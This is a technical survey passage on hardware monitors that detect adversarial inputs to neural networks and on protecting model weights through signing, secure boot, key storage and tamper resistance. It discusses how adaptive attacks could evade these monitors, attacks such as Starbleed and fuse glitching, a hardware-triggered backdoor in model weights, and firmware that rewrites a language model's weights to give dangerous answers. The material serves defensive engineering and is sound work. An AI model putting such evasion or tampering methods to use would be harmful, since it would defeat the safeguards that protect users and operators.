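In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) put a 10-ohm resistor in a microcontroller's supply line and record the voltage across it, which follows the current. The recording of one run is called a power trace. Because of noise, a trace from an ordinary picture looked almost identical to one from a picture altered with PGD. A difference appeared when they averaged 150 traces of each kind, but an attacker may submit an altered picture only once. To decide from a single trace, they keep only a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, where every trace had a peak. They also record only the network's last layer, because traces from the earlier layers barely differed between ordinary and altered pictures.

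For each class, the owner records about 100 traces of ordinary inputs before deployment and picks one at random as a template. The owner then compares each of the other traces with the template to get a set of similarity values (correlations, where 1 means the same shape). This setup requires no adversarial examples. In use, the device compares the new trace with the template for the predicted class. A one-sample t-test then estimates how likely an ordinary input is to produce a similarity so far from the average of the recorded values. If the probability is below 1 in 100,000, the device raises an alarm.

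The formula printed in *AdvScan* would not work as a detector. It divides the gap between the new similarity and the average by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the calibration values and n is their number. With 100 values, it would flag any similarity more than 0.47 standard deviations from the average, which includes about 64% of ordinary inputs. Since the detector raised no false alarms in the tests, the software presumably divides by something close to s itself.

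Paul and Zuzak tested three networks on two STMicroelectronics microcontrollers, one with an Arm Cortex-M4 and one with a Cortex-M33. The networks were a spoken-keyword recogniser, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and a three-layer network for handwritten digits. They generated adversarial inputs with PGD, its single-step version FGSM, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest alteration that changes the class. Out of 318,400 ordinary and adversarial inputs, the detector missed 40 adversarial ones, 24 of them on the keyword network, and raised no false alarms. Overall accuracy was 99.987%. The paper's headline figure of 99.984% matches the result for the Cortex-M4 chip alone.

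The classifier takes 0.96 ms and the check adds about 1.64 ms, for a total of about 2.6 ms. Paul and Zuzak do not say which of the three networks this was, and the same delay would matter less for a slower one. They calculate that the total would be 12.6 ms over a fast serial link and 871 ms over the slowest if a second microcontroller analysed the trace. The designer can withhold the classifier's answer until the check finishes, or release it at once and accept that the system may briefly act on an adversarial input.

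Two details make the on-chip version less certain than these numbers suggest. Recording a 26.25 MHz signal directly requires at least 52.5 million samples a second. The external converter takes 105 million, but the converters inside the microcontrollers take just over 5 million. The paper does not explain how the filter works at that rate, or which converter produced the detection results. The test program also signalled when the last layer started and ended. The owner of a sealed program would have to locate that layer from the shape of the trace, which Paul and Zuzak consider possible but did not try.

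### Radiation, supply voltage and analogue currents

A monitor can also work without being connected to the device. In *EMShepherd*, Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2023) held a probe near an FPGA accelerator and recorded its electromagnetic radiation with an oscilloscope. They cut each recording into segments and converted each segment into a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time. For each segment, they trained a network to guess the class of the input picture from the radiation alone. The best of these networks was right 70% of the time when choosing among ten kinds of clothing.

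The outputs of these networks form a profile of the picture. Each class has its own autoencoder, a network that compresses data and rebuilds it, trained on the profiles of ordinary pictures. The system raises an alarm if the autoencoder for the predicted class rebuilds a new profile badly. Like AdvScan, the system learns only from ordinary inputs.

With a threshold that rejects 10% of ordinary clothing pictures, EMShepherd detected on average 91% of PGD examples and 94% of Carlini–Wagner examples. It detected nearly all of them for most classes, but only 66% to 75% when the attack caused the classifier to label the picture "T-shirt" or "shirt", two classes it often confuses. EMShepherd produces its result 169 ms after the classifier finishes. It also needed at least 2 billion samples a second to work well, so the equipment suits an inspection station better than a cheap camera. Ding and colleagues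 repeated the test on a larger network with CIFAR-10, where detection still worked but was less accurate.

*UniGuard* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2024) builds the sensor from the FPGA's own circuits. Logic gates slow down when the supply voltage drops, so the sensor measures how far a clock signal travels along a chain of gates in a fixed time. It occupies less than 0.5% of the FPGA and draws 0.079 watts, 4% of the total. The network that interprets the readings is much larger and runs on a separate computer, where each result takes 0.14 seconds.

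Unlike AdvScan and EMShepherd, UniGuard learns from examples of attacks. These include adversarial inputs, triggers for hidden behaviour planted during training, and queries meant to copy the model. Yan and colleagues ran it on NVDLA, the accelerator design behind DNNGuard. It classified 94.0% of traces correctly for MNIST and 93.3% for CIFAR-10, with false alarms on about 4% of ordinary inputs. Accuracy fell to 62.6% for DeepFool and a new copying attack, neither of which was in the training data.

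In some experimental accelerators, the current is the result of the calculation. They store each weight as the conductance of a memristor, a component whose resistance stays where it was last set. When the chip applies the inputs as voltages, the current in column j is

I_j = G_1j v_1 + G_2j v_2 + … + G_rj v_r

where v_i is an input voltage and G_ij is a stored conductance. The memristors do the multiplying, and the wire adds up the currents. Moitra and Panda (2021), in *DetectX*, take the magnitudes of all the column currents in the first layer and add them together. Adversarial pictures gave slightly higher sums than clean ones, but the two ranges overlapped too much for reliable detection. Moitra and Panda therefore retrain the classifier to push the sums apart, then train it further on adversarial examples. In use, a small table converts each sum into the probability that the picture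 is clean.

In simulation, the detector uses about 2.7 billionths of a joule per picture, between a tenth and a twenty-fifth of what two detection networks need. However, the method lowers accuracy on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, the system accepted and correctly classified 80.1% of them, compared with 87% for an ordinary classifier. On a set with 100 classes, it managed 50.1%, compared with 60.2%. The method also requires retraining the classifier, so it cannot protect a sealed program.

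### Counting events inside the accelerator

A chip designer can avoid analogue measurements by adding counters to the accelerator. Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia (2025), in *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters*, propose a design called SAMURAI, which records the share of zeros, the average and extreme values and the number of operations for each layer. A small model on the same chip reads these counts and decides whether the input is adversarial. It learns from ordinary pictures and from pictures altered with DeepFool. (BARE-AI uses counters for another purpose, to find corrupted weights.)

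Rahaman and colleagues tested three classifiers on three sets of images and tried six kinds of model for detecting adversarial inputs from the counts. Accuracy ranged from 90% to 98%, though the paper's headline figure is "up to 97%". They report that detection adds 3.9% to 20.7% to the running time, but they calculate this as a share of the total time, including detection. Relative to the classifier alone, detection adds 4% to 26%. They obtained the counts from software versions of the networks, so the tests do not measure the overhead of building the counters into a chip.

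*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) uses only eight numbers per picture: the average and spread of the pixels, the average and share of zeros in the first layer, the largest value in a later layer, and three measures of the classifier's confidence. It uses 50,000 clean pictures to set a normal range for each number in each class. The monitor flags a picture if any number falls outside its range for the predicted class.

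The comparison needs very little hardware. The monitor compares each of the eight numbers with 20 stored thresholds, which gives a 160-bit pattern, and checks that pattern against ten stored patterns at once. On a small FPGA, this takes two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds, and uses about 7% of the logic and no memory blocks. The two cycles don't include calculating the eight numbers, which the prototype does in software on an ordinary processor.

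TERMon is good at detecting damaged weights. The researchers flipped random bits in the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier. When the damage reduced accuracy by about 50 percentage points or more, TERMon flagged between 66.5% and 100% of pictures. When the damage had no real effect, it flagged about 1%, the same as for an intact model. It also flagged 76.2% of pictures with severely altered contrast, but only 13.6% of photographs of house numbers, which the classifier was never trained to recognise.

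TERMon detects adversarial inputs poorly. At a false-alarm rate of 1.03%, it flagged 16.1% of the PGD images that had fooled the classifier and 1.3% of the FGSM images, the latter barely above the false-alarm rate. Sateesan and Dushku do not claim that it protects against such attacks.

SAMURAI records similar statistics, but its model has numbers for every layer and learned from examples of the same attack it later had to detect. This probably helps explain the gap between 97% and 16%. The use of DeepFool probably contributes too. DeepFool stops as soon as a picture crosses the boundary between two classes. This leaves the classifier nearly undecided, which a measure of confidence can reveal. PGD usually goes much further. A test with only DeepFool is therefore weak evidence about other attacks, and an attacker could continue a little past the boundary.

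### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose that one input in 10,000 is adversarial and that a detector catches every attack but raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary inputs. Out of a million inputs, 100 are adversarial, and all of them cause alarms. The other 999,900 cause 9,999 false alarms. Only 100 of the 10,099 alarms are real, or about 1%. In general, if p is the share of adversarial inputs, d the share of them that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

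pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

When attacks are rare, f matters much more than d. The table gives the formula's results for the published rates, again assuming one adversarial input in 10,000.

| Detector and test | Attacks caught | False alarms | Real alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Zuzak, all attacks | Nearly all | None seen; 0.001% intended | 909 |
| Yan and colleagues, MNIST | 92.1% | 4.1% | 2.2 |
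| Sateesan and Dushku, PGD | 16.1% | 1.03% | 1.6 |
| Ding and colleagues, Carlini–Wagner | 94% | 10% | 0.9 |

By this measure AdvScan is far better than the other detectors, if its false-alarm rate really is 1 in 100,000. That rate assumes that the similarity values follow a normal distribution even far from the average. Paul and Zuzak checked this with 100 values per class, which is too few to show how often a 1-in-100,000 event happens. The absence of false alarms in the tests is better evidence, but Paul and Zuzak do not say how many of the 318,400 inputs were ordinary. If half were, the true rate could still be about 2 in 100,000, and at that rate about 84% of alarms would be real. The tests also used standard sets of pictures and sounds, which vary less than what a camera records in a year.

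SAMURAI and DetectX are missing from the table because their designers do not report a false-alarm rate together with a detection rate. For DetectX, Moitra and Panda give the AUC, which ranged from 0.65 for a weak attack on a 200-class set to 1 for strong attacks. AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. For example, one of Sateesan and Dushku's confidence measures distinguished ordinary pictures from house numbers with an AUC of 0.836, but caught only 2.8% of the house numbers at a 1% false-alarm rate.

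Combining several verdicts reduces false alarms if the problem persists. Corrupted weights affect every picture, so TERMon raises an alarm only when it flags two of the last three pictures. For an intact model, this happens by chance in about 3 out of 10,000 groups of three. At 30 pictures a second, that is still a false alarm every few minutes. A rule of four out of six would give one false alarm in about 9 million pictures if the flags were independent. But successive pictures from a camera look alike, so one wrong flag is likely to follow another. Both rules also miss a single adversarial picture, although they might catch a printed patch that stays in view.

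### Inputs that look normal to the sensor

An attacker who knows about the sensor will try to find an input that both fools the classifier and produces a normal signal. Only *AdvScan* and *UniGuard* report tests with an attacker who takes the detector into account, and neither test is strong.

Paul and Zuzak gave the attacker the detector's probabilities and threshold. The attacker began with a strong alteration to the input and weakened it until the alarm stopped. In all 500 runs, the classifier was giving the right answer by then. But the attacker never tried to make the power trace resemble a normal one.

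A better attack might imitate the internal values of a real picture instead of measuring power. The adaptive attack on *Ptolemy* fooled AlexNet this way, using a picture from another class. AdvScan records only the last layer. If the values entering that layer closely match those of a real picture, the chip multiplies nearly the same numbers by the same weights and should draw nearly the same power. This attack requires the weights, which Paul and Zuzak assume some attackers have. Until someone tests it against AdvScan, the 99.98% figure applies only to attackers who do not imitate normal activity.

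Yan and colleagues tested an attack that uses the detector's verdicts to search for inputs it would classify as ordinary. The attacker sends many slightly different versions of an input, sees how the verdict on each power trace changes, and uses the differences to estimate which alteration would look more normal. After 65,536 queries, the detector still classified almost none of the inputs as ordinary. Yan and colleagues attribute this partly to measurement noise, which hides the effect of small changes.

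The attacker in this test could change each pixel by only 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with 8 in the adaptive attacks that beat most of the detectors in the previous section. The trial changes were typically about a quarter of a unit, so rounding to whole numbers may have erased many of them. The test would be more serious if the attacker had a larger limit, or a substitute model that predicts the power trace from the picture.

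The other designs have not been tested against adaptive attacks. Ding and colleagues call an adaptive attack on EMShepherd "extremely hard" because radiation depends on the data in a complicated way. That may be true for an attacker who has to control the whole signal, but the attacker only needs to stay below the autoencoder's threshold. Moitra and Panda say that DetectX is immune because it contains no neural network. This does not follow, because the sum of currents is a simple function of the pixels, and they follow its gradient themselves when they retrain the classifier. An attacker with the weights could use the same gradient to keep the sum normal. Rahaman and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, and Sateesan and Dushku exclude such attacks from their threat model.

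### A different temperature, chip or model

Temperature, ageing and small differences in manufacture also change a chip's power use. None of the six papers reports testing a detector at different temperatures, or calibrating it on one chip and using it to monitor another of the same type. Paul and Zuzak calibrated separately for each of their two microcontrollers. They say that a new chip or a substantially changed model requires recalibration, and recommend recalibrating periodically as conditions drift. A roadside camera, for example, could need different profiles for summer and winter. Each calibration also has to use inputs that the owner trusts, since an attacker who supplied some of them could widen the range that counts as normal.

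Yan and colleagues ran the closest test of a physical change by moving their sensor to three other places on the same FPGA. Accuracy fell from 94% to between 41% and 48%. After they added some traces from each new position to the training data, it rose to between 70% and 91%. Because moving the sensor a few millimetres lowered accuracy this much, a detector trained on one board will probably not work on another without retraining.

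In the DetectX simulations, random variation between memristors reduced detection, but the main results come from simulations without this variation. The simulator does not model temperature.

Digital counters avoid most of these problems, because the same picture and weights should give the same counts on every chip at any temperature. A detector that uses them still needs a new profile for each new model. UniGuard might work better on new models, because its training data came from 400 networks for MNIST. But Yan and colleagues split the traces randomly between training and testing, and do not report a test using only networks that were new to the detector.

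### Signals that reveal secrets

A signal that shows whether a picture is normal also reveals something about the picture. Ding and colleagues say their detector protects privacy because it never receives the user's pictures. But one of their networks could identify the type of clothing in a picture from radiation 70% of the time, and anyone with a similar probe could do the same. Attackers have also used power and radiation measurements to recover the structure of networks and, in some cases, their weights.

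Yan and colleagues argue that their voltage sensor is not a leak, because only the defender can read it. This argument fails if other software on the device can read the sensor, since the team used the same kind of sensor in an earlier attack on the same accelerator. Access to event counters needs to be restricted too. Rahaman and colleagues cite an attack that used a processor's ordinary performance counters to work out which types of layer a network had.

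Some protections for the weights would also hide the signals the detector needs. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of these leaks and the countermeasures, cites accelerators that use masking, which mixes the values with random numbers so that power use reveals less about them. The better the masking works, the less information about the input a power or radiation monitor can pick up. A designer who needs both masking and detection would do better with counters inside the chip, which can read the values before masking hides them.

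## Storing weights, keys and firmware on the device

Every detector described so far relies on values that the developer set before delivery, such as weights, thresholds and class paths. These values reach the device in a file that passes through networks and factories and usually ends up in exposed external flash. Each time the device starts, it must verify that the file is the one the developer released and decrypt it without revealing its contents.

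### From trained weights to a signed package

For a small device, the developer converts the trained four-byte weights to one-byte integers. Each integer q stands for the real value

w = s(q − z)

where s is a scale factor and z is the integer that represents zero, which for weights is often 0 itself. Suppose the largest weight in one row of a matrix is 0.635. With s = 0.005, that weight becomes 127, the largest value a signed byte can hold, and a weight of 0.3 becomes 60. Developers commonly give each output channel of a layer its own scale factor. ResNet-110, the classifier in the running example, has about 4,150 output channels, so its scale factors take up about 17 KB, compared with 1.7 MB for the weights.

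Small changes to that 1% of the file can have large effects. If an attacker doubles s in the example, the weight of 0.3 becomes 0.6 and every other weight in the row doubles too, although the stored weight bytes are unchanged. Many detectors also produce their final score as an integer with a scale factor. An attacker who sets that factor close to zero keeps every score below the threshold. A signature that covers only the weight matrices would not detect either change.

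Next, a compiler packs the weights into blocks that match the accelerator. If the chip multiplies 16 rows at a time, the compiler adds six rows of zeros to the classifier's last matrix, which has 10 rows of 64 weights, increasing its size from 640 to 1,024 bytes. Some formats store the scale factors inside the blocks. In one version of GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, each block holds 32 one-byte weights and a two-byte scale factor. Some formats are also riskier to open than others. Files in Python's pickle format, long the default for models made with the PyTorch library, can run code when they are loaded. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of their layout.

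The complete package also needs the order of the layers, the settings for cropping and scaling images, the detector's threshold and tables, a version number, and the update settings. The update settings specify whose signatures the device accepts, which versions it may install, and whether it allows debugging. An attacker who can edit these settings can make the device accept their own signature instead of having to forge the developer's.

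To sign the package, the developer computes its hash, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes, and then uses a private key to generate a signature from the hash. The device computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. NVIDIA describes this procedure for the models in its catalogue. Each model comes with its signature, which any user can verify with a public certificate.

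The developer should sign a single list of the hashes of all the parts instead of signing each part separately. Otherwise an attacker can combine authentic parts that do not belong together. For example, a threshold is valid only for one classifier, one detector and one kind of camera. A threshold from last year's detector would have a genuine signature, but it might be higher than any score this year's detector can produce.

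Some values cannot come from the developer, such as the templates for Paul and Zuzak's power monitor, which must be made anew for each chip. The device can protect these values with an authentication tag, computed using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The developer can still sign upper and lower limits for them, so that someone who tampers with the calibration cannot move a threshold so far that the detector never raises an alarm.

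A signature proves who released a file, but the file may still contain a flaw that the signer missed. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports a demonstration by the security company CertiK in which hidden behaviour in a model's weights appears only on certain chips, because chips differ slightly in how they round numbers. A developer could test such a model on one kind of chip, sign it in good faith, and ship it to devices with chips that trigger the hidden behaviour.

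To keep the package confidential, the developer encrypts it with a random key and then encrypts that key separately for each device. For 10,000 cameras, the developer encrypts the 4.3 MB of weights once and a 32-byte key 10,000 times. The device should check the encrypted file before it decrypts anything, so the signature or tag has to cover the encrypted data. FPGA makers learned why this order matters from the Starbleed attack, described below.

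### Secure boot and old versions

The program that checks the signature is also stored in memory, and an attacker could replace it with one that accepts any signature. Secure boot deals with this by using a chain of checks that starts with something nobody can rewrite.

When the device powers on, the processor runs a short program stored in read-only memory on the chip. It reads the bootloader, which is the first piece of changeable software, and the maker's public key. It hashes the key and compares the result with a value that the maker burned into the chip. If they match, it uses the key to check the bootloader's signature, and runs the bootloader only if the signature is valid. The bootloader checks the operating system or main firmware in the same way, and the firmware checks the model package. The read-only program, the burned-in hash and the circuits that use them form the root of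 trust.

If a stage of secure boot skips its check, everything loaded after it is unprotected. Many products with secure boot check their firmware but load the model as ordinary data, so an attacker can replace the detector without causing a check to fail. The textbook chapter *Security & Privacy* notes that makers of small machine-learning devices often use default passwords and unsecured firmware updates, so these devices may have no such checks at all.

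The designer also has to decide what happens when a check fails. A device that refuses to start won't run altered software, but anyone who can corrupt one byte of its flash can disable it. A common solution is to keep a second signed copy of the software. The device should not fall back to running the classifier without its detector, because an attacker could then remove the detector just by damaging its file.

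A start-up check protects data only if an attacker can't change it afterwards. Hashing 4.3 MB at 100 MB per second takes 43 ms, which is acceptable once per start. But the BirdNET Team's device streams its weights from external flash during every inference, so someone with access to the board could supply the correct file at start-up and a different one later. A designer can prevent this by signing a list of hashes, one for each 4 KB of weights, and having the chip check each piece as it arrives. For the running example, the list has about 1,055 entries and needs 34 KB of on-chip memory. If the device copies the weights into DRAM instead, it needs the encryption and authentication described in the next section.

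A valid signature does not expire on its own, so an attacker can reinstall an old package that the developer signed. Suppose a developer first shipped BEYOND and later replaced it with Yun and colleagues' detector, which stopped more than twice as many adaptive attacks at the larger limit on pixel changes. If an attacker restored the old package, it would still pass the signature check, and the attacker would face a much weaker detector.

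An anti-rollback counter prevents the device from accepting an outdated package. The device stores a number that can only increase, and it refuses any package whose signed version is lower. A simple counter is a row of fuses, and the device blows one fuse for each increase. A row of 64 would last a little over five years if every monthly update advanced the counter, so makers usually advance it only when an old version has a security flaw. Some flash chips offer a larger counter, which accepts a new value only with an authentication tag that the processor computes using a key it shares with the chip.

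The device should advance the counter only after the new version has started successfully. Otherwise a faulty update leaves it with one version that does not work and another that it is no longer allowed to run. Once the counter has advanced, an owner whose new detector rejects too many legitimate pictures can't go back to the old one until the developer signs it again under a higher number.

### Where the keys are

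Secure boot needs only a public key, which the device must protect from changes but doesn't need to keep secret. Decrypting the weights requires a secret key that remains stored when the power is off. Device makers commonly store this key in one of four places.

One-time fuses are tiny conductors on the chip that a strong current changes permanently. They cost little and need no battery. According to *JustSTART* (Ender, Hahn and colleagues, 2024), UltraScale FPGAs from Xilinx, now part of AMD, can store in fuses the secret decryption key, a hash of the public key, and two settings that make the chip refuse unencrypted or unauthenticated bitstreams. However, the key remains in the silicon for as long as the chip exists, unless the device destroys it by blowing the remaining fuses. This gives someone with a good enough laboratory plenty of time to look for it.

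A physically unclonable function derives the key from accidental differences between chips. When SRAM powers up, each cell settles at 0 or 1, depending on tiny manufacturing variations. Most cells settle the same way each time. The device corrects the few that do not, using data recorded when the maker set it up, so it computes the same key at every start. No key exists on the chip while the power is off. The correction must keep working as the temperature changes and the chip ages, for the life of the product, and the key is as exposed as any other once the chip is running.

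Battery-backed memory is a small piece of SRAM with its own coin cell. It can lose its contents almost at once, so it suits a device that has to erase its key when someone opens it. If the battery fails, however, the device loses its key and can't run its model until a technician loads the key again. Researchers have also extracted a key from an FPGA's battery-backed memory by heating parts of the chip with a laser and using the resulting changes in current, according to work cited in *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2021).

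A secure element is a separate small chip, like those in bank cards, with its own processor, memory and defences against probing. It suits keys that never have to leave it, such as one that signs messages from the device. A key for decrypting weights is harder to protect because the accelerator chip usually does the decryption, so the key has to travel to it across the circuit board. A probe could capture the key there unless the two chips encrypt their connection, which requires the accelerator chip to have its own secret. A secure element therefore works best with fuses or a physically unclonable function on the accelerator chip to provide that secret.

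In data centres, the key might not be on the machine before it starts. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to its protected computing services, does not allow the platform operator, who runs the servers and installs their firmware, to hold unencrypted weights or model keys. A separate service releases the key after the machine has proved what software it is running. A later section describes this process.

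### Meshes, sensors and erasure

The first step in resisting tampering is to make the memory hard to reach, for example by filling the case with hard resin. High-security devices add a mesh, a layer of very fine conducting lines around the circuit board or across the top of the chip. A small monitoring circuit sends signals through the lines. If someone drills through the mesh or grinds it away, the signals change and the circuit erases the keys. The circuit needs a battery because thieves normally unplug the device first.

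Sensors detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. A voltage sensor detects sudden dips that could make the processor skip an instruction. A light sensor under the package detects when someone opens it. A temperature sensor detects cooling, which an attacker can use to preserve the memory's contents without power.

Encrypting the weights makes it practical to erase them. Clearing a large flash chip can take minutes, but clearing a 32-byte key takes a fraction of a millisecond and makes every weight encrypted with it useless. This works only if no unencrypted copy remains, so a device that has decrypted its weights into DRAM also has to clear or encrypt the DRAM.

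The US standard FIPS 140-3, published in 2019, adopts the requirements of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. It defines four levels of protection for cryptographic modules, the devices or parts of devices that hold keys and encrypt data. The levels differ most clearly in their physical requirements, but also in how users log in and how the software is built.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
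|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial-quality components |
| 2 | An opaque case or coating, with seals or surfaces that show traces of opening |
| 3 | A strong case or hard coating; erasure of keys when someone opens a cover; a response to abnormal voltage and temperature, or tests showing that they do no harm |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, with immediate erasure; an active response to abnormal voltage and temperature; protection against deliberately caused faults |

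Level 2 is of little use in a roadside camera that nobody inspects, because it relies on the owner noticing a broken seal. Level 3 is a reasonable target for a device that strangers can steal. Level 4 comes closest to stopping a patient attacker with a laboratory, but few products reach it.

A certificate covers only what is inside the maker's declared boundary. A camera can contain a Level 3 module that stores the model key securely, while the accelerator beside it uses unencrypted weights in ordinary DRAM. A buyer should ask whether the boundary includes the accelerator and its memory, because in most products it will not.

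Automatic erasure also gives attackers a way to disable the device. If a camera's temperature limits are too tight, anyone with a can of freezer spray could make it erase its key, and a cold winter might do the same. Designers therefore set the limits well outside normal conditions, which lets an attacker heat or cool the device to some extent without triggering erasure.

### What fits in a secure element

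Most detector models are too large to store whole in the secure element, where the mesh and sensors would protect them. Microchip's ATECC608, a common low-cost secure element, has about 1.3 KB of storage, and NXP's SE050 has 50 KB. The running example's classifier and detector need 4.3 MB, which would fill 86 SE050 chips.

The connection is slow as well. A serial link that runs at one million bits per second and uses nine bits for each byte takes about 39 seconds to load 4.3 MB. The processor in a secure element is also small and has no multiply-accumulate arrays, because the maker uses the area and power for protection.

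A small detector could fit in 50 KB. The smallest one that Yun and colleagues tried has 73,588 weights, which is too many at one byte each but would fit at half a byte each, possibly with some loss of accuracy. Sateesan and Dushku's monitor needs only 160 thresholds and ten 160-bit patterns, or about half a kilobyte if each threshold takes two bytes. Many secure elements run only the fixed commands their maker supplies, so the designer would need a programmable one.

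The secure element can protect the detector's thresholds and compare them correctly with the eight numbers it receives, but those numbers come from the main processor. An attacker who has taken over the software on that processor can send eight ordinary values while the classifier handles an adversarial picture. Running the detector in a secure element therefore protects against an attacker who rewrites the flash, but not against this one. If secure boot already protects the main processor's software, the secure element is more useful for guarding the key and the version counter than for running the detector.

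### FPGA bitstreams and Starbleed

An FPGA's bitstream defines its circuits and can also contain the initial contents of its on-chip memory. It may therefore hold a small classifier and its detector, together with their weights. Most FPGAs lose their configuration without power and load the bitstream from an external flash chip at every start, so an attacker can often read that chip or record the transfer. Manufacturers began to offer bitstream encryption around 2000. The owner stores a key in the FPGA, and a fixed circuit called the configuration engine decrypts the bitstream as it loads.

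Starbleed, which Ender, Moradi and Paar published in 2020, broke this protection on the Xilinx 7-Series. It needed only access to a configuration interface of an FPGA with its key installed, whereas earlier attacks needed costly equipment for power measurements, infrared probing or other methods. Many boards expose such an interface for debugging, and some connect it to a microcontroller that an attacker can reach over a network.

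The attackers read the encrypted file without learning the key. They altered it so that the configuration engine decrypted a piece of it and put the result in a register that remained readable. The engine then detected that the file's authentication tag was wrong and reset the chip, but the reset did not clear that register. Each attempt revealed 32 bits. Recovering the complete bitstream of one mid-sized chip model took 3 hours and 42 minutes.

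Ender and colleagues also broke the authentication. The key for the authentication tag was inside the encrypted bitstream, and the chip had no independent way to check it, so an attacker who could make the FPGA decrypt chosen data could also forge a bitstream that the chip accepted. In a system with a detector, decrypting the bitstream exposes the weights of both models and any keys in the design. An attacker who can forge a bitstream could also load a circuit that looks the same from outside but reports every input as benign.

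Xilinx confirmed the flaw one day after the team reported it in September 2019, and said it could not fix the flaw without changing the silicon. The team's university likewise quotes Paar as saying that only replacing the chip closes the gap (Ruhr University Bochum, 2020). Xilinx had half the FPGA market and earned about 35% of its revenue from the 7-Series, and such chips can stay in service for decades. The older Virtex-6 was partly vulnerable.

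Starbleed did not affect the newer UltraScale series, and Moradi told All About Circuits that the flaw was very unlikely to recur in the latest products. It did not recur, but four years later the 2024 team found a different flaw by sending the chips large numbers of systematically altered bitstreams and watching for unusual reactions. The search rediscovered Starbleed on the 7-Series without human guidance. It also found JustSTART, a way around the signature check on UltraScale chips that lets an attacker load a modified bitstream. Like Starbleed, JustSTART cannot be patched, but owners can avoid it by enabling encryption and signature checking together.

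That advice helps only owners who can still choose or change their devices' configuration. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2023), an Austrian university, draw two broader lessons from Starbleed: a chip should authenticate data before using it, and the part that nobody can patch should be as small as possible, with the rest in reconfigurable circuits. The 7-Series configuration engine acted on commands in a file before checking the file. Software can easily make the same mistake by parsing a model file before verifying its signature.

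An FPGA can also be the root of trust for a larger machine. Ender and colleagues mention Thrangrycat, an attack on Cisco routers whose root of trust was an FPGA. If such a chip accepts an altered bitstream, every later check in the chain depends on a circuit the attacker designed.

### Fixed weights in an ASIC

An ASIC designer can avoid loading weights by building them into read-only memory, where the pattern of connections in the silicon represents the bits. Nobody can overwrite these weights, restore an older version or intercept them on the way from a flash chip, and the device needs no key to decrypt them. Read-only memory also uses less area per bit than SRAM.

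Confidentiality is harder to maintain. The factory needs the weights for the chip layout, so the designer must trust it with the model. Someone who buys the device can remove the chip's layers and photograph the connections under a microscope, and in some types of read-only memory the bits are directly visible in the photographs. Encryption and erasure cannot protect the weights, because the weights are physically part of the chip.

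Weights that cannot be changed are an even greater problem for a detector. Yun and colleagues showed in their comparison that a detector can become useless within a few years. A company that had fixed such a detector in silicon would have to replace every chip, and it could not retrain the detector on adversarial examples.

Updatable weights avoid this problem, but they again require signatures, counters and keys. A designer could instead fix the early layers of an image classifier, which respond to edges and textures, and keep the last layers, the detector and its threshold in rewritable memory. The secure part of the system would then have much less to check at each start. However, updates could not repair a weakness in the fixed layers, and an attacker who photographed the part of the chip that holds them would permanently know most of the classifier.

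### Blowing fuses on an NVIDIA chip

In November 2026, *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) showed that the owner of an NVIDIA GA100 chip could still change the configuration that its fuses are meant to fix permanently. The GA100 is the basis of almost 20 products, including the A100, a data-centre GPU. NVIDIA uses fuses to switch off defective parts and to turn the same silicon into cheaper models, such as the CMP 170HX, a card for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

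Kate disturbed the supply voltage while the chip was reading its fuses, which made the fuse controller allow further changes. She could then blow fuses of her choice, and she turned a card sold with 8 GB of memory into one with 80 GB. Ernicke, in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*, reports that this worked fully on nine of ten cards, while the tenth reached 64 GB. The method requires soldering and between 1 and 48 hours of repeated attempts. The changes are permanent, and a mistake can ruin the card.

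The altered cards also had about 120 to 126 working processor groups, compared with 70 as sold and 108 in a regular A100. In one test of half-precision arithmetic, an altered card was 1.18 times as fast as an A100. Amir (2026) cautions in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that the claim of higher speed rests on that single benchmark. The memory result is better supported, partly because others had already unlocked 64 GB on the same card through software, which Krohn (2026) presented in September in *FACEB13D exploit*.

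Kate's work unlocked product features but did not reveal any keys or weights, and she told NVIDIA's security team before publishing. She points out a design error in the GA100: blowing some of its fuses removes restrictions. Because restoring a blown fuse is prohibitively expensive, a careful designer makes every additional blown fuse restrict the chip further.

The same rule applies to the fuses behind secure boot. An attacker who can blow fuses gains nothing from one that makes the chip require signatures, but can get debug access to the chip by blowing one that allows debugging. Blowing fuses can turn a 0 into a 1 but never the reverse, so a stored key hash is easy to corrupt but hard to replace with a chosen value. An attacker could also use up an anti-rollback counter, after which the device would reject every package the developer has ever signed. Storing a check value next to each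 setting lets the chip detect such changes, but it still has to stop working when it does.

### Firmware that changes the model after the check

A server contains several small computers besides its main processor. The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators restart and update the machine remotely, even when it is switched off. A data processing unit (DPU) handles network and storage traffic and may have direct access to the main memory. Each runs its own firmware. An attacker who controls one of them can change the weights after the model file has passed every check.

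Eclypsium, a firmware security company, demonstrated this with NVIDIA in October 2026 by altering a language model's weights in memory on an NVIDIA platform. 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that one altered model gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, and users could not tell.

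According to Kalaycı's summary in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (2026), the attacker must first control the DPU or the BMC, and certain protections must be switched off. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change the code and data in the machine's memory. NVIDIA responded that such scenarios were already known and that strong controls on memory access block this route. Two independent hardware specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible.

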